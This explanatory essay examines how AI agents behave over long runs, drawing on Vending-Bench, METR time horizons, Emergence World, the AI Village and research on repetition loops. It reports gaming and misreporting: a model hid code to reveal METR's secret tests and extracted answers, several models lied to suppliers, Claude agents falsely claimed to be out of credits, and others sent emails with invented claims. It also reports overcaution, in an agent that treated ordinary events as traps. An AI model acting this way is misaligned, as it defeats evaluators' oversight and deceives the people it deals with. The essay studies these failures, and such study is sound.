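Fable 5.2, which came 12th on the November leaderboard, had a different problem. It recognised the test and even recalled from the original paper that each product has a preset reference price and level of sales. 新智元 reports that it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Its memory was also weak, and Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to caution. The suspicion was partly justified, since the test does contain dishonest suppliers, but an agent that expects traps everywhere will earn little even if its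 behaviour stays the same throughout the run.

Some of the differences may also be noise. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, whose score has a margin of ±$2,094, and each average comes from only five or six runs. The final balance depends on bargaining and appetite for risk as well as coherence. Dishonesty can also raise it, and several of the models lied to their suppliers.

### METR's time horizons

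Vending-Bench is long because it involves thousands of small decisions, whereas METR's long tasks can't be split into independent pieces. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

A model's 50% horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

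The best models now have much longer horizons than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 59-minute horizon Ord used for his half-life model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61 hours, and their 80% horizon at about an hour and a half. METR judged that companies' unreleased models probably reached 16 hours or more at 50%, and three to four hours at 80%.

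If agents failed at a constant rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but the estimate is only an hour and a half. Newer agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than their results on long ones would suggest. As with Ord's curve, this could mean that the failure rate falls during a task or only that some tasks are harder than others, but METR's repeated runs support the second explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

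METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable because its test suite has too few tasks that long. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people who were new to each problem, as a freelancer would be.

Cheating makes the figures even less certain. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had passed on tasks of more than eight hours. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating.

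METR has relied on judgement as well as measurement to assess the strongest models. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the model's upper limit. It thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The weaknesses it saw were misreading instructions and misjudging which results mattered, and an agent can show both in its first hour. In November METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

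Progress is slower where answers are hard to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Exponential growth in some abilities continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but none of the evaluations that the models designed were useful to METR's staff.

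### Runs that lasted for days and worked

In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported that month, in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, that the system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean has certified the proof.

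In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and experts had missed it in two years of review. This is weaker evidence about how an agent performs alone, because a person working alongside it can notice when it goes wrong.

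Under the simple formula r^H, both results should have been unlikely. A system that works for three days must take a very large number of steps. If 1% of steps go wrong and no errors are repaired, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about one in 23,000. Either the error rate is tiny or, more plausibly, most errors do no lasting damage.

### The arithmetic of repair

Suppose an agent makes an error on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *c* of those errors before they do harm. Its chance of completing *H* steps is then

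P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))^H

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, repairing 90% of those errors raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. Repairing 99% would let the agent complete tasks about a hundred times as long as it could with no repairs, at the same success rate.

The same formula shows how an agent might break down late in a run without making more mistakes than before. If the share of mistakes it repairs falls from 90% to 80%, the rate of lasting errors doubles, and if the share falls to 50%, the rate is five times as high. The 2025 vending machine runs fit this pattern. Misreading a delivery date is a small error, and the runs failed because the agents didn't correct it.

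Repair can also introduce errors. If an agent's checks catch 90% of errors but spoil 1% of correct steps, its chance of success over 100 steps falls to 33%, slightly lower than with no checking. Some of the models that Sinha and colleagues asked to check their own sums made new mistakes this way. A verifier, which is a check outside the model such as a test suite or Lean, rarely spoils correct work and so makes a large *c* much easier to reach.

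Verifiers also make it safe to start again. If the 1,000-step task with a 1% error rate is divided into ten 100-step stages, with a reliable check after each, an agent that repeats failed stages will need fewer than three attempts per stage on average. It will finish the whole task in about 2,700 steps, whereas without the checks it would almost never finish. Starting each stage afresh also clears the agent's context of errors that might lead to more.

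Another method is to make several attempts in parallel and keep one that passes the check. If each attempt at a 100-step task has a 37% chance of success, and the attempts fail independently, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of five succeeds. This helps far less on a long task without intermediate checks, where even 10,000 attempts would probably all fail. It also doesn't help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

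All of this depends on a check that the agent can't fool. If cheating can pass a test suite, the suite will select for it, and more attempts make a cheat more likely. Repair also works only if the agent can undo its mistakes. A wrong step in a proof wastes only time, but Opus 4.8 couldn't recover the $9,000 it sent for a membership. That may be one reason agents could prove a famous conjecture in days and still run a vending machine at a quarter of its estimated potential.

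### Counting the runs that nobody hears about

Companies publish the runs that succeed, and a system with only a 2% chance of solving any one problem has a 64% chance of solving at least one of 50. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is therefore weak evidence of how often a three-day run produces anything useful. But one verified success is enough to refute LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate until long outputs fail, because that argument implies such a result is practically impossible.

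Tests that count every run, such as Vending-Bench and METR's suite, are better sources for how often models break down. They suggest that degeneration within a run limited what agents could do in early 2025, but that poor judgement now limits the best models more. Degeneration still happens, as Opus 4.8's hundred rewrites show, and neither test covers a year of real work.

Judgement also failed in two tests from November and December 2026 that used real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own business, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses with real money, and all 15 businesses lost money. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that they had only 77 hours, which is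 hardly long enough for a new shop to find customers. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made 11 sales and lost about $200 each. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but it spent little on advertising and sold nothing.

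## What do agents do when left running for weeks or months?

A METR task ends when the work is done, and Vending-Bench ends after a simulated year. In 2025 and 2026, three projects instead left models running for weeks or months with open-ended goals: a set of radio stations, five simulated towns, and a group of agents with their own computers and a shared chat. These projects give rare direct evidence of what agents do when their work has no set end, although none is a tightly controlled experiment.

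### Four radio stations

*We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes an experiment that ran for roughly six months. The company gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models one station each, with the same prompt and $20. Barrett Media (2026) reported that each model was to build a radio personality and turn a profit, and that it controlled its own music library, programming, money and contact with listeners.

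The Gemini station first used the phrase "Stay in the manifest" on 6 January. By 14 January it was repeating the phrase 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. One template then filled about 99% of its commentary for 84 days, nearly half the experiment. This repetition collapse was stable once it formed, probably because a phrase that fills a model's context is an easy pattern to continue.

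Grok's speech broke down, so its station came closest of the four to incoherence. Claude Haiku 4.5 went through a devotional phase, then an activist one. According to Barrett Media, the Claude station spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air. That looks more like drift than collapse, because the station moved from one theme to another instead of getting stuck repeating one phrase. Neither theme had much to do with making a profit, though.

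The GPT station stayed quiet and steady. It had the same prompt and budget as the others and, like them, no end point, so those conditions alone don't make a station collapse.

These results can't reliably characterise the four models, because each station ran only once and Andon Labs changed the models midway. A loop can settle into different patterns from slightly different beginnings, so Gemini might settle on a slogan in every run or only in this one. When Andon Labs published its results in May, Claude Opus 4.7 was running the Claude station, but cheap models had run the stations for long stretches before that, so the Claude station's results come from several models of very different ability.

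The new models also started with the station's history, so one that kept up an old habit might only have been continuing the earlier text. If it dropped the habit, the swap itself may have been the reason. The harness was a simple loop, and a better one might have prevented some of the repetition.

The experiment shows that a model can repeat itself for months without anything in the loop stopping it. The stations made only a few hundred dollars between them, and Gemini's $45 deal was the only real sponsorship. Income was the obvious measure of success, but there was too little of it to indicate which of a model's habits were driving listeners away.

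### Five towns of ten agents

The company Emergence AI built a setting where actions had clearer consequences. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, live news and weather, and over 120 tools. The agents could publish blog posts, pay each other, and change the town's laws with a 70% vote. Their energy fell constantly, and an agent died when its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three.

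Five copies of the town ran for about 15 days. In four of them, one model ran all ten agents. In the fifth, the four models were mixed. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports how many punches, thefts and acts of arson the agents committed, and how many agents survived:

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
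| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |

Grok's town had about 46 crimes a day, the same as Gemini's, though it looks like the most violent because it ended so soon. All ten Gemini agents survived, so crime alone doesn't explain why the Grok agents died. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they died because they did not do what was needed to stay alive.

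The totals are approximate. The paper's breakdown by agent for the mixed town adds up to 237 crimes instead of 352. The researchers ran each town several times and found the same general outcome, but they published figures from only one representative run of each. They also chose small or cheap models to save money, and ran Grok with its reasoning switched off.

### Bad from the start or worse over time?

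Most of the violence in these towns began almost at once, so it was not degradation. In Grok's town, one agent punched another within hours, and five of the ten agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. Akkil and colleagues report that Gemini's agents committed crimes at a nearly constant rate.

A second count in the same paper suggests that Gemini's town got worse, though the rise may not reflect more violence. A model read every logged action and flagged possible violations, and its flags rose from about 36 a day in the first week to about 73 a day in the last. But it also flagged failed attempts and diary entries that merely mentioned a crime, and agents have more crimes to write about as a town's criminal history grows.

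The design also encouraged the violence. Agents had ready-made tools for punching, stealing and arson. The prompt gave each agent an "Influence" score that decayed over time and listed ways to restore it. One was to write good blog posts. Another was to "assert social dominance through physical interactions" such as punching, although the next sentence called violence criminal. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime and told agents to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict".

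A model that takes this as a cue to play a violent character would not necessarily damage property in a real job. The Claude and GPT-5-mini agents had the same prompts and tools but hardly used the tools, so the models do differ in how they respond to such cues. The figures are much weaker evidence of how any of them would behave after two weeks of ordinary work.

### Claude agents in bad company

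Two Claude agents lived in the mixed town, and one of them, Kade, committed offences that no agent committed in the Claude-only town. On the tenth day, Kade threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora had already burned down Kade's home twice and burned the library twice. Emergence AI takes Kade's offences as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours, though this makes the events sound more dramatic than they were.

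Kade committed only these three offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none. All three were against the agent that had attacked Kade, so Kade seems to have been retaliating, not adopting the town's habits generally. Nobody in the Claude-only town burned anything, so Kade's counterpart there had nothing to retaliate for. It also took only 1,826 actions. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, it would have committed one or two offences, so it is not surprising that it committed none.

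Agents running the same model also behaved very differently in the mixed town. Two of its three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences in the breakdown by agent, and the third committed three. Crime in the town later levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but a simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents died, which is when crime levelled off according to the company's own post.

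### The orderly town

Claude's town had no crime, but its agents lied more than those in any other town. They told others that they had no credits and were about to shut down, although the town's records showed they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages. The model that read the logs flagged nothing in this town until the tenth day, so even the town that looks most stable changed over time.

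The logs do show the change, but the evidence for it is very limited. The 29 flagged messages came from only about six episodes, as the same lie told to five agents counted five times. Eleven of the 29 came from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react.

The Claude agents also almost always agreed with each other. Of their 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% were in favour, even though the prompt told them not to vote for everything. They added 32 articles to the town's constitution but created only one new tool, which they used six times. The town had settled into passing laws, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether those laws did any good.

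At least one agent was still doing organised work late in the run. On the twelfth day in the mixed town, when most of its neighbours had died or were about to, the other Claude agent published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions, cited four earlier papers by the town's agents, and made four predictions to score later. Whatever the quality of the analysis, an incoherent agent could not have produced it.

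### More than a year in the AI Village

The AI Village comes closer to real work. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and they share a group chat. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the project began in April 2025 with four agents working two hours each weekday, and by the following summer the agents worked four hours. The organisers set a new goal every one to four weeks, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a blog. Otherwise, they send only one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, according to AI Village.

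An agent keeps its memory from one goal to the next. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that the agent decides what to add to a memory file after every 40 actions, and continues from a summary of the file when it gets too long. Over many rounds, the agent's conclusions tend to stay in memory, but the circumstances behind them are lost.

The organisers report mixed results from the first nine months. In 2025, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, and recruited 39 people for an experiment that had no control condition. But Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, also describes agents that abandoned their goals, sometimes for weeks. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 kept turning to spreadsheets instead. o3 once referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist,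 the other agents accepted it, and they all lost more than eight hours.

Some of the misconduct affected people outside the project. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their work, most of which contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because most of the addresses didn't exist. The organisers then searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so, but most of the false claims came without any such stated intention.

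### The agent that thought it was under attack

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has been in the Village since April 2025, is the best-documented case of an agent that stays stuck. It often clicked on the wrong part of the screen and blamed the computer. In 2025 it spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help. The organisers then fixed its computer and talked it out of the idea.

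*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes a week in which Gemini led the other agents in documenting 26 supposed bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz are enthusiasts with no connection to the project, and they don't present their account as rigorous. In December 2025 the Village's director told the agents that most of the bugs were their own mistakes. Gemini accepted this and recorded the episode in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". By June 2026 the problem had returned, and Gemini was writing a manifesto with "irrefutable proof" of a hostile intelligence inside its computer.

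This time the organisers asked the other agents to help. The agents told Gemini that its theory was probably wrong and persuaded it not to take down its firewall. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) adds that Gemini ran basic network tests, which disproved the theory. The conversation took nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later. Gemini resumed its assigned goals but was no better at them, and it went back to blaming its misclicks on bugs instead of an enemy.

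Gemini accepted three corrections in about a year, and a similar belief returned after at least two of them. This fits the idea of an attractor. A correction removes the belief but not the misclicks, which keep looking like evidence for a new one.

It is harder to tell whether the pattern comes from the model or from this one agent's memory. As Tekofsky points out, the Village has only one instance of each model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory held a long list of past "errors" that made the next misclick look like another fault. Gemini 3 Pro, which had a separate memory, also described its environment as hostile. That suggests Gemini models share the tendency, but Gemini 3 Pro may have got the idea from Gemini 2.5 Pro's messages, which it had been reading in the shared chat. Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents pick up the same idea and stop attempting tasks because they thought the computers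 were broken.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also repeated itself. When something blocked its work, it posted nearly identical "I will wait" messages hundreds of times, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile written by another model. In one message, it recognised the loop but continued it: "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." During an autumn 2025 goal in which the agents coached each other out of such habits, Gemini stayed silent for nearly three hours, which AI Digest counted as a breakthrough.

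### How newer models behave

The cruder failures have become less common. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 21 messages an hour over its time in the Village, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro sent three, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Both were equally active, taking about 170 computer actions an hour.

By the end of 2025, Tekofsky reported that newer agents stayed on task longer and made fewer false claims. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. GPT-5.2 had shown none of o3's habits, but OpenAI had released it only that December, which left at most a few weeks for any to develop.

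In spring 2026 the organisers repeated the charity goal with newer models. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes most of the drop to the audience. In 2025, viewers could join the chat, where they helped the agents and often donated. By 2026 the chat was closed to viewers and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The 2026 agents did more impressive work, including several websites and a promotional video. The amount raised is therefore a poor measure of how the models changed, but it does show how much the 2025 agents benefited from talking with viewers.

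The newer agents also wasted time in new ways. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what was going on, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid getting new tasks. Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. Kimi K2.6, added in the last days of the fundraiser, soon began posting spam and waiting around like the others.

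This behaviour is closer to running out of useful ideas with time left over, and none of it is a meltdown. Each comment or search may well have been coherent, and an agent on a task with a clear end would have had less reason to keep going.

Memory can still distort what these models do. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted which threads to avoid on a discussion site because the agents there were talking in circles. After a round of compression, the note had become a list of forbidden threads, with the stated aim of preventing "context collapse within the simulation". The organisers have both versions of the file, so the change in meaning is unusually clear. Gemini still avoided the threads, but the reason in its notes now resembled the older model's fears.

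### Nothing to finish and little to check

These patterns are probably more likely in all three projects than in task work. A coding agent stops when it has finished, so a bad habit can last only as long as the task, whereas a radio station has no end point. Even in the Village, where goals change every few weeks, Tekofsky found that the late 2025 agents became less effective once they had done the most obvious work. After that, an agent has to keep choosing what to do next, and its own recent behaviour is the easiest guide.

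A radio station also has no verifier. If a coding agent writes the same broken function twice, the tests fail twice, and the failure adds something new to its context. The Gemini station could say "Stay in the manifest" for the 229th time in a day without getting any such feedback. Under the repair formula, an agent can fix only the errors it can notice, and hardly anything on a radio station marks repetition as an error.

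Feedback from other agents is a weak substitute for independent evidence, because those agents may rely on the same mistaken claim. The agents who accepted o3's contact list added no evidence for it. Gemini's recovery in June 2026 went better partly because it included a network test, whose result didn't depend on what any agent believed.

Missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. The GPT radio station stayed steady with little feedback. The GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World died even though their prompt displayed their energy level and warned in capital letters that they would die if it reached zero. Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it, which weak models often fail to do. The 2025 vending machine agents also broke down, even though they could check their stock and bank balance at any time.

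Measuring how much feedback matters would require running the same model in the same harness with and without it. The Village organisers did something similar when they gave agents the goal of playing as many games as possible in a week. When the agents could talk, they announced which games they were doing well at, others switched to those games, and the agents who switched scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the goal without shared information, each agent stuck with the game it had started with. The feedback in the first run came from other agents, but it was based on actual scores.

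## Why do models fall into repetition?

Missing feedback helps explain why a radio station kept repeating one phrase for months, but not why a model would start repeating itself. People rarely repeat themselves in writing. In Wikitext-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

### How copying feeds itself

A model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. With greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token, while a higher temperature makes the choice more random. In either case, words already in the context become more likely to appear again.

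In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in a model about the size of GPT-2 Large, which is tiny by current standards. They fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token. For example, a model is more likely to continue with "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. With just one earlier copy, more than 90% of tokens were more likely than they had been the first time. The probability kept rising with each further copy until it levelled off.

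This happened even with sentences made of random words. The effect was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own output.

Part of the copying comes from a known circuit of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of these heads, first found in very small models. One head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The other, called an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If the text contains A followed by B, a later A makes B more likely. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), induction heads dominate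 the output so heavily in a bad loop that other heads have little influence.

Removing the induction heads would do more harm than good. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which disabling them removed most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. A coding agent also has to copy file and function names exactly.

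Models do learn to suppress copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines sentences in which one name has appeared twice and the correct next word is a different name. In three small models, it finds attention heads that lower the probability of the repeated name, and these heads develop later in training than copying does. That may be one reason small, lightly trained models loop the most. Xu and colleagues targeted repetition directly by training their model on artificially repeated sentences and penalising it for raising the probability of the next copy. The model then repeated itself much less and was no worse at predicting ordinary text.

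Copying explains why a loop continues better than it explains why the loop starts. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had small open models continue the openings of 16,000 human sentences with greedy decoding, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. They then put each repeated phrase in a prompt twice, without the text that had preceded it. The output was the same, but when the model was copying from the prompt, its confidence started low and rose over several cycles. When the loop had arisen by itself, confidence was high from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little. The heads that both cases shared became fully active only after about two cycles. Some other process seems to produce the first repetitions, and the copying circuit contributes once there is repeated text to copy.

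### Loops inside a long answer

A problem the model can't solve can start a loop. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes at great length, and some get stuck partway through. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school maths contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

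Many of these models are distilled, meaning that a developer trained them on the written reasoning of a larger model. With greedy decoding, a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, compared with 4% for the larger model whose reasoning it was trained on. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

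A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra looping to what the student failed to learn, and use a simple maze to show how this can happen. At a junction with five exits, the training examples take the correct exit 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. A model that has learned which exit is correct will take it, but one that can't tell the exits apart spreads the 70% evenly, giving each exit 14%, while returning to the start keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely action, which is now returning to the start, so the model goes back and forth.

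A small model trained from scratch on these mazes did roughly this, reaching the goal in about 5% of attempts, when picking an exit at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. An agent whose command has failed may be in a similar position. It can always rerun the command, which is easy to learn, but the right fix may be hard to tell from several wrong ones.

Pipis and colleagues also found loops where nothing was hard to learn. In another version of the maze, the examples showed exits being tried at random until one worked. The model learned to choose almost at random, but it slightly preferred some exits, and these preferences tended to be the same each time it returned to the junction. Its top choice was unchanged in about 80% of consecutive visits. Copying its earlier choices can't fully explain this, because its second choice, which it never acted on, also stayed the same in 60% of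 cases.

Raising the temperature almost eliminated this second kind of loop, increasing the success rate from 44% to about 99%. It helped less where the model hadn't learned which exit was right. In a version of that maze whose examples included some wrong turns, the model at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because randomness gets a model out of a loop but doesn't teach it what it failed to learn.

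In the maze where the model had only slight preferences, training on examples that slightly favoured untried exits eliminated greedy loops, and the model succeeded every time. Reinforcement learning had little effect in the one real comparison available. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had a light round of it, looped about as often as the version without. Poor distillation can also produce long reasoning that never reaches an answer. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) attributes this to small models reproducing the form of a large model's reasoning without its logic.

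*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) introduced a test of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. The open reasoning models looped on between 15% and 62% of them. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, and neither looped on the 2025 AIME problems. These stronger models looped much less, even on problems chosen to cause loops. Both are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

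The loops in words usually began when the model got stuck. It would write "Wait" or "But", try again, and make the same points in new words. It began to repeat sentences exactly only later, when its next token was almost certain. Loops of digits began in long calculations and still occurred even at temperature 1.

### A toy model of a catchphrase

Repetition can also build up across messages, from a habit too slight to notice in any one of them. The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the chance that a message contains a certain phrase is

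P(phrase) = a + b × s

where *s* is the share of recent messages that contain it. The number *a* is how often the model would use the phrase with no examples of it in the context, and *b* is how strongly it copies its recent messages. The share stops changing when it equals the chance, so that s = a + b × s, which gives

s = a / (1 − b)

Suppose that *a* is 1%, that the phrase is absent at the start, and that the messages come in batches, each of which responds to the share in the batch before. The share then grows as follows:

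| Strength of copying (*b*) | After 10 batches | After 100 batches | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 63% | 100% |

After ten batches, the two stronger copiers look almost the same. One will settle at using the phrase in one message in five, and the other will eventually use it in every message. A short test can therefore miss a repetition collapse that a run of several months would reveal.

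The formula also multiplies any initial difference between models, so one that few people would notice in a single conversation becomes a noticeable difference in personality. At b = 0.95, a model that starts with the phrase in 1% of messages ends with it in 20%, and one that starts at 3% ends at 60%.

Text from outside the model weakens the effect. If tool results make up half of what the model has recently read, *b* might halve, from 0.95 to 0.475, and the phrase would settle at about 2% instead of 20%.

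In this model, clearing the context helps only temporarily, because the share climbs back to the same level. Real copying is probably less regular. If it becomes strong only after a couple of repeats, as Mahaut and Franzon's results suggest, there may be two stable levels, one low and one high. A chance cluster of repeats early in the run could then determine which level it reaches, and clearing the context could bring the share down and keep it low. Each radio station had only one run, which isn't enough to tell whether there are one or two stable levels.

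### Cycles without any history to copy

Some loops form even when the model can't see its earlier repetitions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, giving them only the latest version each time. The wording soon began to alternate between two forms. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote that the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, "serves as a safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9, and that it "acts as a protection" in round 8.

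Wang and colleagues scored these cycles by comparing versions two rounds apart. The score is 1 minus the average share of the text that differs, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 on English sentences, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. They argue that the cycles arise because paraphrasing is reversible. If "protection" is a model's most likely substitute for "safeguard", and vice versa, the model will keep swapping them. They found similar cycles when models repeatedly polished or clarified a text, so an agent that keeps revising its own plan may end up alternating between two drafts.

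Tacheny saw no cycling when he had a model paraphrase repeatedly, but he tracked the text's meaning, so he could have missed the cycle Wang and colleagues found between two wordings that mean the same thing. Their procedure also encouraged stock wording, because in each round they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. The cycle weakened when they chose among the candidates at random.

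The cycle was still hard to break by other means. Switching randomly between four prompts, or even four models, did not end it, which suggests that different models tend towards many of the same phrasings. A higher temperature made the versions differ more without ending the cycle, and still higher settings produced nonsense. Editing 5% of the text between rounds lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73 when Wang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 when they moved words around. Showing the model an extra earlier version and telling it to differ from both produced a cycle of three forms.

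### Two copies of one model

When two copies of one model talk to each other, each reads text it might well have written itself. No user brings the conversation back to a task, so there is little to interrupt a habit they share.

The best-known result comes from the system card (a safety and behaviour report) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When copies of the model were left to talk freely to each other, they drifted into what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. According to a summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and near-silence. One such conversation included the line "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn", quoted in *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic researchers Bowman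 and Fish. In the system card, Anthropic described the state as "remarkably strong and unexpected" (quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*) and said it had not intentionally trained for it.

Later Claude models still settle into habits, but less strange ones. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of seven models. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online digest of the card, Sonnet 4 most often discussed consciousness (about 72% of conversations), Opus 4.6 whether it was merely performing (46%), and Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself (50%). Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, in half of its conversations. *Section 7*, another page of the digest, adds that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in loops that were coherent but kept returning to the conversation itself.

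Even Opus 4 looked less extreme in this test, where consciousness was the main topic of only about 35% of its conversations. The two figures for Opus 4 measure different things, since a conversation can reach the blissful state without being mainly about consciousness. The opening instructions may also have differed.

Models from other companies fall into different patterns of repetition. In 30-turn conversations from February 2026, with five opening prompts, two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and then keep refining them. In one conversation that started with rock climbing, they ended up repeating "Grades are local" to each other. When a system prompt banned frameworks and protocols, they still produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. Copies of Grok moved from concrete topics to mystical wordplay and then to a farewell they never finished. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5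 got stuck less, but one pair said goodbye and then exchanged empty messages.

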